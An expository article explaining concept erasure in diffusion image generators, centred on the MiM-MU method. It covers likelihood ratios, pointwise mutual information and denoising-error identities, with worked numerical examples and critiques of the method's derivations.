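# Removing a concept from an image generator by minimising the mutual information between the concept's name and the images

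## What does it mean to remove a concept from an image generator?

Concept erasure means changing the weights of a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a kind of object, a celebrity's face or nudity. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the generator learned from its training images. The generator is called the *original model* before the change and the *edited model* after it.

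Researchers also call concept removal "unlearning", although elsewhere in machine learning that word has a narrower meaning, which is cancelling the influence of particular training examples, for instance to satisfy a right to be forgotten in privacy law. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) distinguish the two in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. The distinction matters because nobody has a list of the examples behind a style, which may come from a large and unknown part of the training set, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*.

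One definition, from information theory, is that an edited image generator has lost a concept when the images it produces carry no information about the concept's name. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, MiM-MU, on this definition.

### Why developers want erasure

Text-to-image generators train on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web, which include material that developers would rather not reproduce. Explicit imagery is the clearest example. Gandikota and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator whose weights anyone can download, on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the results. Generators can also imitate living artists. Adding "in the style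 of" and an artist's name to a prompt is often enough to produce a recognisable imitation, and by 2023 several artists had sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. Cheng and colleagues list privacy as a third concern, because generators can reproduce individual training images. This is a separate problem from imitating a style. Gandikota and colleagues found that the generator had captured the styles of the five contemporary artists and series they examined, but they saw no direct copies of specific works.

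Filtering a generator's images and steering it away from a concept during generation both work badly once the weights are public. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored images when it detected explicit content, but the code was also public, so users could switch the filter off. Similarly, anyone with the weights can run a generator without the steering.

Retraining on cleaner data avoids that weakness but takes a lot of computation. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit pictures out of a five-billion-image collection before training on it, and the training took 150,000 hours of graphics processor time. On the same benchmark, Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 images with exposed body parts, a little over half the earlier number, and users complained that picture quality had suffered.

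An edit to the weights takes far less compute than retraining, and every copy of the model file includes it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) covers attacks that bypass erasure, so Gandikota and colleagues were too confident when they claimed that users could not circumvent such an edit even with full access to the weights.

Developers now also have a legal reason to prevent some outputs. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A provider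 whose generator has other purposes breaks the rule only if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. The legislature's reasoning, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as examples of safeguards. Concept erasure is not among these examples and the law does not require it, but it might help developers comply.

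### How a diffusion model makes an image

The generators at issue are diffusion models. Training begins by ruining pictures. Take a training image x₀ and add random Gaussian noise to it in T small steps, where each step shrinks the previous image slightly and mixes in a little fresh noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · (fresh noise)

Here βₜ is a small preset number. Because a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian noise, one can jump from the clean image to any step at once:

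xₜ = aₜ x₀ + σₜ ε,  with aₜ² + σₜ² = 1

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise. As t grows, aₜ falls towards 0 and σₜ rises towards 1, until almost nothing of the image remains.

A neural network then receives the noisy image xₜ and the step number t, and estimates the noise in the image as ε̂. Training lowers the average squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖² over many images, noise levels and draws of noise. Rearranging the last equation turns the noise estimate into an estimate of the clean image, (xₜ − σₜ ε̂)/aₜ.

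To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards. At each step, the network predicts the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and the result goes back into the network. Removing all the noise in one step would give a blurred picture, because at high noise levels many pictures could have produced the same xₜ, and the network's best estimate is an average of them. Each small step narrows the range of possible pictures.

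A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The noise-predicting network receives these vectors through cross-attention layers, which compare each location in the image features with every word of the prompt and mix the vectors of the best-matching words into that location. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which was made from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while other layers contributed in both cases.

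The network is also trained to work with an empty prompt. The *conditional prediction* ε̂(xₜ|y) is the noise the network predicts in a noisy image xₜ when the prompt is a concept's name, y. The *unconditional prediction* ε̂(xₜ) is the noise it predicts in the same image when the prompt is empty. Sampling with y as the prompt gives images from a distribution p(x|y), and sampling with the empty prompt gives images from p(x), the *marginal distribution* of the original model.

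Stable Diffusion does all of this on compressed images. It uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers. Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise in the space of these arrays, called the *latent space*, and the decoder turns the final array into an image. Compression saves computation without changing the mathematics, so x can stand for either the image or its latent array.

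### What the predicted noise means

Noise prediction has an exact statistical meaning, and the information-theoretic approach to erasure depends on it. The estimate that minimises squared error is always an average, so a perfectly trained network would output E[ε|xₜ], the mean of all the noise that could have produced this xₜ. Now consider p(xₜ), the density of noisy images at step t. It is a blend of Gaussian bumps, one around each shrunken clean image aₜx₀. Differentiating the logarithm of a single bump with respect to xₜ gives −(xₜ − aₜx₀)/σₜ², which equals −ε/σₜ. Averaging over the clean images that could lie behind xₜ gives

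∇ log p(xₜ) = −E[ε|xₜ]/σₜ ≈ −ε̂(xₜ)/σₜ

The left-hand side is the *score*, the direction in which a small change to xₜ raises its log probability fastest. Predicted noise is therefore the score multiplied by −σₜ. The sign is negative because noise leads away from probable pictures and the score leads back to them. Gandikota and colleagues use this relation, known as Tweedie's formula, to turn statements about probabilities into statements about noise. The relation holds only approximately for a real network because its predictions are not perfect averages.

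The same relation holds with a prompt, where ε̂(xₜ|y) gives the gradient of log p(xₜ|y). By Bayes' rule, log p(xₜ|y) − log p(xₜ) equals log p(y|xₜ) − log p(y), and the last term does not depend on the image. Subtracting one prediction from the other therefore leaves

g(xₜ, y) = ε̂(xₜ|y) − ε̂(xₜ) ≈ −σₜ ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

This difference is the *prediction gap*. Up to scale and sign, it is the direction in which to change a noisy image xₜ to make y a more probable description of it. The gap therefore gives the generator an implicit classifier for p(y|xₜ), even though no classifier was trained.

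Most image generation already uses the gap, through a technique called *classifier-free guidance*. At every step the sampler replaces the plain prediction with

ε̂(xₜ) + α · g(xₜ, y)

With α = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with α = 1 the result is the ordinary conditional prediction. In practice users set α above 1 to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. In terms of scores, the sampler follows ∇ log p(xₜ) + α ∇ log p(y|xₜ), so a negative α would push the picture away from y.

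To see how the gap behaves, suppose each "image" is a single number. Half of all images equal +1 and have the label y, and the other half equal −1. The noise level has aₜ = 0.8 and σₜ = 0.6, and the network is perfect.

| Noisy image xₜ | Probability of y given xₜ | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.03 | −2.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.33 |
| +0.8 | 0.97 | −0.07 |

The gap is large where the concept is almost certainly absent and nearly zero where it is plainly visible. The gap measures how fast p(y|xₜ) would rise if the image changed, and this rate can be small because the probability is already close to its maximum. The size of the gap at a single noise level may therefore be a misleading measure of how much of the concept is in an image.

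### Three families of erasure

Cheng and colleagues sort existing methods by how they change the model's behaviour on the unwanted concept. Some methods redirect the model to a substitute. For example, Kim and Qi describe training the edited model so that its noise prediction for "Van Gogh" matches the original model's prediction for "artist". A substitute too close to the concept leaves traces of it, while one too far away damages other images. Other methods, such as the negative-guidance fine-tuning of Gandikota and colleagues, train the model to move against the prediction gap, so they need no substitute. A third group suppresses internal activations, mostly in the cross-attention layers, so that the concept's name no longer has much effect on the image.

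Kim and Qi divide the same literature by how a developer carries out the change: by gradual fine-tuning, by solving directly for new weights in one calculation, or by intervening at generation time. Their categories don't correspond one-to-one with those of the first scheme. Redirection to a substitute, for example, can use either fine-tuning or a direct solution. Interventions at generation time don't change the weights, so they fall outside concept erasure as defined above, and a user who has the weights can skip them.

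Removing a concept assumes, as Xie and colleagues state, that concepts are at least partly separable inside the network. But a picture usually contains several concepts, and an edit aimed at one tends to affect the others.

### Removal and retention

Any method must stop the model from producing the concept (*removal*) while leaving it able to produce everything else as well as before (*retention*). Either is trivial to achieve alone, removal by making the model output only grey squares and retention by leaving the model unedited.

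Researchers disagree about how much removal has to cover. Kim and Qi say that a prompt naming the concept should not produce an image typical of it. Cheng and colleagues say that no image from the edited model should show any trace of the concept, whatever the prompt. The weaker goal may be enough for an artist's style, since people who want the style usually ask for it by name. It is not enough for nudity, which can appear in response to prompts that never mention it.

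Pursuing the stronger goal tends to harm retention more, as Gandikota and colleagues found when they erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning only the cross-attention layers removed the style when a prompt named him and barely changed other artists' styles. Fine-tuning the layers outside cross-attention removed it more thoroughly, but also removed features of his style from images in other painters' styles. Many later methods try to repair such damage by training further on other concepts or by penalising departures from the original model on them. Cheng and colleagues call this *compensation*, and they designed MiM-MU to work without it.

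Let p and ε̂ be the original model's probabilities and noise predictions, let q(x) be the distribution of images that the edited model produces, and let ε̂ₑ be the edited model's noise predictions. Retention means that the edited model's output for other prompts stays close to the original's. Removal, in the strong sense, means that p(y|x) is close to 0 for every image x from q. Cheng and colleagues first write this condition for an "oracle classifier" that recognises the concept without error, but no such classifier exists.

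## How does Bayes' rule turn "no trace of the concept" into a likelihood ratio?

Training needs one number to push down. The condition that p(y|x) be close to 0 for every image the edited model makes is a long list of requirements, one per image. Cheng and colleagues turn the list into a number by averaging the logarithm of the probability over the edited model's images:

minimise E[log p(y|x)], where x comes from q

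Calculating this average directly would take the oracle classifier that nobody has, so they rewrite the probability with Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

A text-to-image generator already contains two of the three quantities on the right, p(x|y) and p(x). The remaining quantity, p(y), is the overall frequency of the concept, or its *base rate*, and it does not depend on the image. Taking logarithms shows why that helps:

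log p(y|x) = log [p(x|y)/p(x)] + log p(y)

The last term is the same whatever images the edited model produces, so minimising the average of the left-hand side is the same as minimising the average of the first term on the right. That term depends on the *likelihood ratio*, p(x|y)/p(x), and not on the classifier. A ratio of 10 means the image is ten times as probable when the prompt is the concept's name as when there is no prompt. A ratio of 1 means the name makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the name makes the image less probable.

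The 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues divides each image's original probability by the same p(y|x), whereas Cheng and colleagues minimise p(y|x) directly. To estimate the ratio, they compare a diffusion model's noise predictions with and without the concept's name.

If the goal were only to lower p(x|y), a generator could do well by producing television static, because static is very improbable when the prompt is "Van Gogh". Dividing by p(x) prevents this, because static is just as improbable when the prompt is empty, so the two small numbers cancel. The ratio doesn't measure image quality, however. A common image and a bizarre one count equally if their ratios are equal, so nothing in this objective protects retention.

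### Which model supplies which probability

Every probability in the formula comes from the original model, whose weights stay fixed. The edited model supplies only the images. Cheng and colleagues compare this arrangement to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Here the original diffusion model replaces the discriminator and is not trained.

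The frequency of a concept in a collection of images, p(y), is the average of p(y|x) over the collection. It is constant here only because the images come from the original model, which does not change. Erasure should lower the average over the edited model's images, so if p(y) were computed from those, it would fall during training and could not be dropped from the formula.

If the base rate were the edited model's own average, the ratio could not distinguish a generator that always produces the concept from one that almost never does. A model that made only images with p(y|x) = 0.95 would have a base rate of 0.95, and one that made only images with p(y|x) = 0.001 would have a base rate of 0.001, so every image from either model would have a ratio of 1. With the original model's base rate in both cases, the first model's ratio is 950 times as large as the second's.

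Because p(y) drops out, there is no need to know it. This helps because the generator does not contain p(y), which depends on how often captions name the concept. However, a ratio by itself no longer corresponds to a particular probability. A ratio of 28 means that p(y|x) is about 0.95 if the concept's base rate is 0.0337, but less than 0.0003 if the base rate is one in 100,000.

Bayes' rule may hold only approximately when a real generator replaces the oracle. The rule requires p(x) to be the average of p(x|y) over all prompts, weighted by how common each prompt is. This should be roughly true for a diffusion model, because it learns its predictions for the empty prompt and for captions from the same pictures, but training doesn't enforce it.

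The meaning of y also changes. An oracle classifier would give the probability that x shows the concept, but a generator trained on captioned pictures gives something closer to the probability that a caption for x would name it. These probabilities differ when captions omit what a picture plainly shows. If most captions of nude photographs mention only the photographer and the place, the generator's p("nudity"|x) for such a photograph may be low even though the nudity is obvious.

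### An example with three kinds of image

Suppose that the original model makes only three types of image: paintings in the style to be erased (A), other paintings (B) and photographs (C). Multiplying each type's share of unprompted images by its probability of y, and adding up, gives the base rate:

p(y) = 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0337

Dividing each type's probability of y by this base rate gives its likelihood ratio.

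| Image type | Share of images with an empty prompt | Probability of y given the image | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Share of images with y as the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: painting in the style | 0.02 | 0.95 | 28.2 | 3.34 | 0.56 |
| B: other painting | 0.28 | 0.05 | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| C: photograph | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.030 | −3.52 | 0.02 |

The logarithms are natural, so their unit is the *nat*. The last column is the first column multiplied by the ratio. Naming the style raises the share of paintings in that style from 2% to 56% and lowers the share of photographs from 70% to 2%.

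Type B paintings are not in the style, but their ratio is above 1 because being a painting is evidence for the style. The original model produces paintings 98% of the time when given the style's name, against 30% when unprompted. Lowering the ratio therefore pushes the edited model away from paintings in general and towards photographs, which harms retention. Cheng and colleagues describe this kind of entanglement as statistical dependence, meaning that the probability of two concepts occurring together is not the product of their separate probabilities. If the style's name and paintings were independent, they would occur together about 1% of the time (0.30 × 0.0337), but they do so 3.3% of the time. Cheng and colleagues leave the problem to future work and suggest splitting the information into parts that are unique to one word and parts that several words share.

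The average log ratio can also make a model that keeps more of the style look better. Suppose one edited model makes half its images in the style and the other half photographs, while another makes only paintings of type B. The first has the lower, and so apparently better, average log ratio (−0.09, compared with 0.39), but its average p(y|x) is 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the second.

This happens because a logarithm measures proportional change. Lowering a probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the average as much as lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05, so photographs with very low probabilities can offset images that plainly show the style. The lowest possible average satisfies the original condition, because replacing a painting in the style with a photograph always lowers the average. But training usually stops short of the minimum, and an intermediate average may be a poor guide to how many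 images still show the style.

### Pointwise and average mutual information

Cheng and colleagues call the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the mutual information between the concept's name and the image, and they name their method after it. They use the symbol I(x, y) both for the log ratio of a single image and, in another formula, for an average over all images and concepts. In the formula for the average, they also subtract log p(y) instead of log p(x), apparently by mistake.

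The log ratio of one image and one concept is the *pointwise mutual information*:

i(x; y) = log [p(x|y)/p(x)] = log [p(y|x)/p(y)]

Early information theorists such as Robert Fano called this pointwise quantity "mutual information" and added the word "average" when they meant the average, as Finn and Lizier (2018) note in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*. Today "mutual information" means the average. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) follow that convention in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, which applies both quantities to diffusion models. The difference matters for erasure because only the pointwise quantity can be negative.

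Finn and Lizier explain the sign by what an observation rules out. Learning that y holds rules out every case in which it does not, and the probabilities of the remaining cases scale up to sum to 1. In the example, y rules out 0.9663 of the total probability, so the rest grows by a factor of about 30. Paintings in the style lose only 0.001 of their 0.02, so their share rises steeply. Photographs lose 0.6993 of their 0.70, so their share falls despite the scaling. Finn and Lizier call an observation *misinformative* about an image when it lowers that image's probability.

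They also split the pointwise quantity into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

i(x; y) = [−log p(y)] − [−log p(y|x)]

The first part is how surprising the concept is before anyone sees the image, and the second is how surprising it is afterwards. The split was already familiar, but Finn and Lizier prove that it is the only one that meets four reasonable requirements, including that the contributions of successive observations add up correctly. In the example, the first part is always 3.39 nats. The second is 0.05 nats for a painting in the style, 3.00 for another painting and 6.91 for a photograph.

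Erasure can therefore change only the second part. The pointwise quantity is at most −log p(y), which it reaches when the image makes the concept certain. It has no lower bound, because −log p(y|x) grows without limit as p(y|x) approaches 0.

Averaging the pointwise quantity over the images that the original model makes for one concept gives an intermediate quantity:

KL(p(x|y) ‖ p(x)) = the average of i(x; y), where x comes from p(x|y)

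This is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. KL(a ‖ b) is the average of log(a/b) over draws from the distribution a. It measures how far b is from a, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Swapping a and b usually changes the value.

A KL divergence can never be negative. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average of log(b/a) over draws from a is at most the logarithm of the average of b/a. That average is at most 1, because it adds up probabilities under b, and so its logarithm is at most 0. Reversing the sign gives the result. In the example,

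0.56 × 3.34 + 0.42 × 0.39 + 0.02 × (−3.52) ≈ 1.97 nats

where the calculation uses unrounded values. Photographs contribute a negative amount, but they are so rare when the prompt names the style that they hardly affect the total.

*Mutual information* in the modern sense takes one more average, over all concepts in proportion to their base rates:

I(X; Y) = the average of KL(p(x|y) ‖ p(x)) over y

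If the example has only two cases, captions that name the style and captions that do not, the divergences are 1.97 and 0.016 nats respectively. Weighting them by 0.0337 and 0.9663 gives a mutual information of about 0.08 nats, which is small largely because the style is rare.

Minimising this full average would be the wrong goal. If Y ranges over all prompts, I(X; Y) measures how strongly the images depend on the text, and at zero the prompt would have no effect on the images. Erasure has to remove this dependence for one concept and preserve it for the others, so the one-concept divergence is closer to what Cheng and colleagues want.

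Even that match is exact only at the start. Before the first training step, the edited model is a copy of the original. If the prompts name the concept, its images come from p(x|y), and the average log ratio is the one-concept divergence, 1.97 nats in the example. Once training changes the edited model, the images come from some other distribution q while the ratio still belongs to the original model. The average log ratio then equals a difference between two divergences:

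E[i(x; y)] = KL(q ‖ p(x)) − KL(q ‖ p(x|y)), where x comes from q

The average falls as q moves away from the images that the original model makes for the concept's name, or towards those it makes for an empty prompt. If q equals p(x), the first divergence is zero and the average in the example is −2.29 nats. If the edited model makes only photographs, the average falls further, to −3.52 nats. Training therefore minimises an average of pointwise mutual information over the edited model's images, and calling this average mutual information wrongly suggests that it cannot fall below zero.

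### Zero information leaves the base rate

The floors differ because the goals differ. Mutual information is zero only when the name and the image are independent, meaning p(x|y) = p(x) for every image and concept. Bayes' rule then gives p(y|x) = p(y), so seeing the image leaves the probability of the concept at its base rate, 0.0337 in the example. The original aim was to make p(y|x) close to 0, and photographs in the example already have a p(y|x) of 0.001, about 1/34 of the base rate.

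Suppose an edited model treats the style's name exactly as the original model treats an empty prompt. The picture is then independent of whether the prompt was the style's name or empty, so nobody could tell from a picture which prompt was used. But 2% of the pictures are still paintings in the style, because the original model makes that many without a prompt. The original model would give each of these paintings a p(y|x) of 0.95, as before. Only the average of p(y|x) over all the pictures equals the base rate.

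The images can be independent of the style's name even when the style is common. A generator that painted every picture in the style, whatever the prompt, would have zero mutual information between the name and its pictures. Under a strict reading of the definition, in which a concept is lost when the images carry no information about its name, this generator would count as a success. Scoring the images with the original model avoids that absurd result, because every picture would have a log ratio of 3.34.

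Cheng and colleagues use both goals at different points. They first require p(y|x) to approach 0, which sends the log ratio towards minus infinity. In an appendix they note that the log ratio has no lower bound and warn that the model might break down if training does not stop in time. They therefore switch to a squared version of the prediction gap, which cannot be negative and reaches its minimum when the log ratio is zero, where the concept's probability equals its base rate.

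They present the squared version as another way of writing the same mutual information because, as Kong and colleagues show, both it and the log ratio have mutual information as their average. The two averages agree for a perfectly trained network when images and prompts come from the original joint distribution. The values for a single image can differ. A photograph in the example has a log ratio of −3.52, whereas its squared version cannot be below zero. The averages can also differ over the edited model's images, which are the ones that matter in erasure. Minimising the squared version is therefore a different objective, with a different minimum.

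The more modest goal of stopping at zero is reasonable because it limits the damage to other images. Pushing the log ratio as low as possible would lead the edited model in the example to make only photographs. How much removal the modest goal gives up depends on the concept's base rate. If one artist's style has a base rate of one in 100,000, an edited model at the base rate would almost never produce it, and the two goals would hardly differ. But if nudity appears in 5% of the images a generator makes unprompted, an edited model that treats the word "nudity" like an empty prompt would still produce a nude image about once in twenty attempts.

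## How can a diffusion model measure the ratio?

A diffusion model predicts noise and doesn't output an image's probability, but its prediction errors determine that probability, because an image that is improbable under the model is also hard for it to denoise. The exact relation comes from research on noisy communication channels and is about a decade older than diffusion models.

### Information and denoising error

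Consider a channel that scales a signal x and adds standard Gaussian noise:

z = √γ · x + ε

The number γ is the *signal-to-noise ratio*. Dividing a noisy image xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜε by σₜ gives z with γ = aₜ²/σₜ². This rescaling loses no information, so results about z also hold for xₜ.

Suppose an observer sees z and tries to reconstruct x. As with noise prediction, the reconstruction with the smallest average squared error is a mean, E[x|z]. Its error is the *minimum mean square error*, mmse(γ). Guo, Shamai and Verdú proved in 2005 that

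dI(x; z)/dγ = ½ mmse(γ)

As the signal-to-noise ratio γ increases, the observer gains information about x at a rate equal to half the remaining reconstruction error. If x is a single standard Gaussian number, the error is 1/(1 + γ) and the information is ½ log(1 + γ), whose derivative is half the error.

The identity concerns an average over all signals, whereas erasure needs a value for each image. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, prove a version for a single x:

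d/dγ KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = ½ mmse(x, γ)

The KL divergence on the left measures how much noisy copies of this image differ from noisy images in general. The right side is the average squared error over many draws of noise when the true image is x. The denoiser is still the best one for the whole distribution, so it does badly on unusual images. Averaging both sides over x gives the 2005 identity again.

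### From denoising error to log probability

To get a probability, Kong and colleagues add up these changes over all noise levels. At γ = 0 there is only noise, and the divergence is zero. As γ grows, z pins down x ever more precisely, and for continuous images the divergence grows without limit. They therefore compare it with the same divergence for a reference distribution, the standard Gaussian p_G, whose density has a known formula. The difference

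KL(p(z|x) ‖ p_G(z)) − KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))

is zero when γ = 0 and approaches log [p(x)/p_G(x)] as the noise vanishes. Its total change is therefore the log probability of x relative to the Gaussian:

log p(x) = log p_G(x) + ½ ∫ [mmse_G(x, γ) − mmse(x, γ)] dγ,  with γ from 0 to ∞

Here mmse_G is the error of the best denoiser for Gaussian data. A larger error from the model's own denoiser lowers log p(x), so the sign makes sense.

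Diffusion models predict the noise instead of the clean image, but converting the formula is easy. The error in the predicted noise is √γ times the error in the predicted image, so the squared error is γ times as large. Changing the variable from γ to its logarithm, λ = log γ, supplies the same factor, because dγ = γ dλ. The result is

−log p(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ)‖² dλ + constant,  with λ from −∞ to ∞

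where E averages over draws of noise. The word "constant" is shorthand. The integral usually diverges by itself, and only its difference from the Gaussian reference is finite.

The same formula holds for p(x|y) if the conditional prediction replaces the unconditional one. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the Gaussian reference and leaves the log ratio:

log [p(x|y)/p(x)] = ½ ∫ E[‖ε − ε̂(xₜ)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ|y)‖²] dλ

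We can estimate the log ratio for an image by adding noise to it and running the network twice on the result, once with an empty prompt and once with the concept's name. We record how much the name reduces the squared error, repeat this for many draws of noise and many noise levels, and add up the results. The log ratio is positive if "Van Gogh" helps the network denoise the picture and negative if the name makes denoising less accurate.

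Cheng and colleagues take their density formula from *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* but give it inconsistent signs. The main text has the correct sign, but the last line of the appendix derivation has a minus sign before the integral, which would make images more probable the harder they were to denoise. They also describe their variable λ as the log signal-to-noise ratio but integrate it from 0. The integral should start at −∞, because the ratio γ starts at 0. Starting λ at 0 leaves out every noise level at which the noise is stronger than the signal.

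### What "exact" requires

The formula for the log ratio is exact for an ideal denoiser, which always outputs the true conditional mean, but a trained network has some additional error. For log p(x) alone, this error makes images look less probable on average than they are. The estimate of the log ratio contains two such errors with opposite signs, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, as Kong and colleagues point out in their later paper, *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*.

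The extra error can be large compared with the log ratio. In *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, Kong and colleagues estimated the density of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with two existing diffusion models. They then trained both models further to reduce the denoising error. The average of −log p(x) fell from −3.56 to −3.84 bits per pixel value for one model and from −4.09 to −4.28 for the other. (Negative values are possible because a density can exceed 1.) A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the estimates changed by roughly 860 and 580 bits per image. The log ratio for a concept with a base rate of one in 100,000 cannot exceed 17 bits. The estimate of the ratio is therefore useful only if the errors in the conditional and unconditional predictions nearly cancel. They may well cancel, since the same network makes both predictions, but the CIFAR-10 experiments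 did not test this because they used no prompts.

The calculation is also exact only if it covers every noise level, from pure noise to none. In practice, researchers sample a finite number of levels, mostly from the middle of the range. This is reasonable because at very high noise the noisy image is almost Gaussian whatever the data, and at very low noise even a simple denoiser does well. Kong and colleagues found that 100 sampled levels were enough to estimate the CIFAR-10 density. *Interpretable Diffusion*, also by Kong and colleagues, found that the highest and lowest noise levels contributed almost nothing to the log ratio.

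Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are less confident about low noise levels in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*. The errors there are so small that a network of limited size learns little from them, and the calculated integral can be too large or fail to converge. They fit a smooth curve to the measurements from noise levels where these are reliable, then extend it to the low noise levels.

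The last condition concerns x, which is an array of pixels in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* but a compressed array in Stable Diffusion. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* does not cover such latent-space models. Stable Diffusion's denoising errors therefore give the probability of the compressed array, not of the picture. The ratio is less affected. If the encoder lost nothing, switching from pixels to compressed arrays would multiply p(x|y) and p(x) by the same factor, which would cancel. A real encoder discards some fine detail, so the compressed arrays can carry less information about the concept than the original pictures, but never more. This matters little for erasure, because the images to be scored start out as compressed arrays generated by the edited model.

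### A form that is never negative

Cheng and colleagues do not minimise this difference of errors. They replace it with the squared prediction gap, using a step from *Interpretable Diffusion*. The unconditional error is the conditional error plus the gap:

ε − ε̂(xₜ) = [ε − ε̂(xₜ|y)] + g(xₜ, y)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ|y)‖² = ‖g‖² + 2 g · [ε − ε̂(xₜ|y)]

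The left-hand side is the quantity inside the integral for the log ratio. If the last term, the *cross term*, were zero, the log ratio would equal

½ ∫ E‖g(xₜ, y)‖² dλ

This is the *squared-gap estimate*. It cannot be negative, and because the noise no longer appears in it directly, it varies less between noise draws.

The cross term averages to zero if the images come from p(x|y). For those images, ε̂(xₜ|y) is the mean of the noise given xₜ and y, so the error ε − ε̂(xₜ|y) has mean zero for every xₜ. Its product with g also has mean zero, because g depends only on xₜ and y. Statisticians call this the *orthogonality principle*. If the error were correlated with anything calculable from xₜ, a denoiser could use the correlation to improve its prediction, so ε̂(xₜ|y) would not be the best prediction.

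For a single image, the cross term is not necessarily zero, so the squared-gap estimate can differ from the log ratio. Cheng and colleagues write the two as equal for an individual image, but the expression they set to zero is an average over images from p(x|y).

The average changes sign if the images come from p(x), the original model's output for an empty prompt. The mean noise behind xₜ is then ε̂(xₜ), so the leftover error averages to ε̂(xₜ) − ε̂(xₜ|y), which is −g. The cross term becomes −2‖g‖², and the total is

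‖g‖² − 2‖g‖² = −‖g‖²

So for unprompted images, the average log ratio is the negative of the squared-gap estimate. A large squared gap means that the concept's name fits these images badly.

For the edited model, let m(xₜ) be the mean noise behind xₜ when the clean images come from q. At each noise level, the difference of errors then averages to

E[‖m(xₜ) − ε̂(xₜ)‖² − ‖m(xₜ) − ε̂(xₜ|y)‖²]

If q equals p(x|y), the second square is zero and the result is E‖g‖². If q equals p(x), the first square is zero and the result is −E‖g‖². For any other q, the squared gap alone does not determine the result. Integrating the two squares over noise levels and halving them gives KL(q ‖ p(x)) and KL(q ‖ p(x|y)). The difference between these divergences is the average log ratio over the edited model's images.

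### A case with two bell curves

A simple example, in which each image is a single number, shows how much the log ratio and the squared-gap estimate can differ. Unprompted images follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and images of the concept follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 0.25. These distributions are compatible if no more than about 3% of unprompted images show the concept.

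The log ratio follows directly from the two densities:

log [p(x|y)/p(x)] = log 2 − 2(x − 2)² + x²/2

At x = 2 it is 2.69, and at x = 0 it is −7.31. Both ideal noise predictions also have simple formulas. At the noise level where signal and noise each make up half of the variance (aₜ² = σₜ² = 0.5), their difference is

g = 0.3x − 1.6 + 0.3ε

The expected squared gap at this noise level is therefore (0.3x − 1.6)² + 0.09. Repeating the calculation at every noise level and integrating over the levels gives the full squared-gap estimate.

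| Images | Log ratio | Squared-gap estimate, all noise levels | Expected squared gap, one noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, typical of the concept | 2.69 | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| x = 0, typical without a prompt | −7.31 | 8.16 | 2.65 |
| Average over p(x\|y) | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.11 |
| Average over p(x) | −8.81 | 8.81 | 2.74 |

The squared-gap estimate and the log ratio have the same average over p(x|y), and their averages over p(x) are equal and opposite, as the algebra requires. For single images, the two need not agree. At x = 2 the estimate is a tolerable approximation. At x = 0 it is 8.16, which as a log ratio would mean that the concept's name makes the image about 3,500 times as probable, when the name actually makes it about 1,500 times less probable.

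As in the earlier example with images at +1 and −1, the gap depends on the slope of log p(y|xₜ), not its value. At x = 0, a small move to the right would make the concept's tiny probability many times larger, whereas near x = 2 the probability changes slowly.

For the same reason, the image with the smallest squared gap may show the concept. In this example the squared-gap estimate is lowest, at 1.05, near x = 3.3. The log ratio there is 2.75, so the concept's probability is about 16 times its base rate. At x = 1.17, where the log ratio is zero and the concept's probability equals its base rate, the estimate is 4.01.

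This is a problem for the reasoning behind MiM-MU. A squared gap of zero on every noisy image would mean that the name and the images are independent in the original model. But that model is fixed, so only the choice of images can lower the average. In the example, replacing images from p(x|y) with unprompted ones is a successful erasure by most standards, yet it raises the average squared-gap estimate from 2.32 to 8.81. Whether the average rises or falls depends on the two distributions, but a rise is likely for rare concepts whose name excludes most images. The average over p(x|y) cannot exceed −log p(y), while the average over p(x) has no upper limit.

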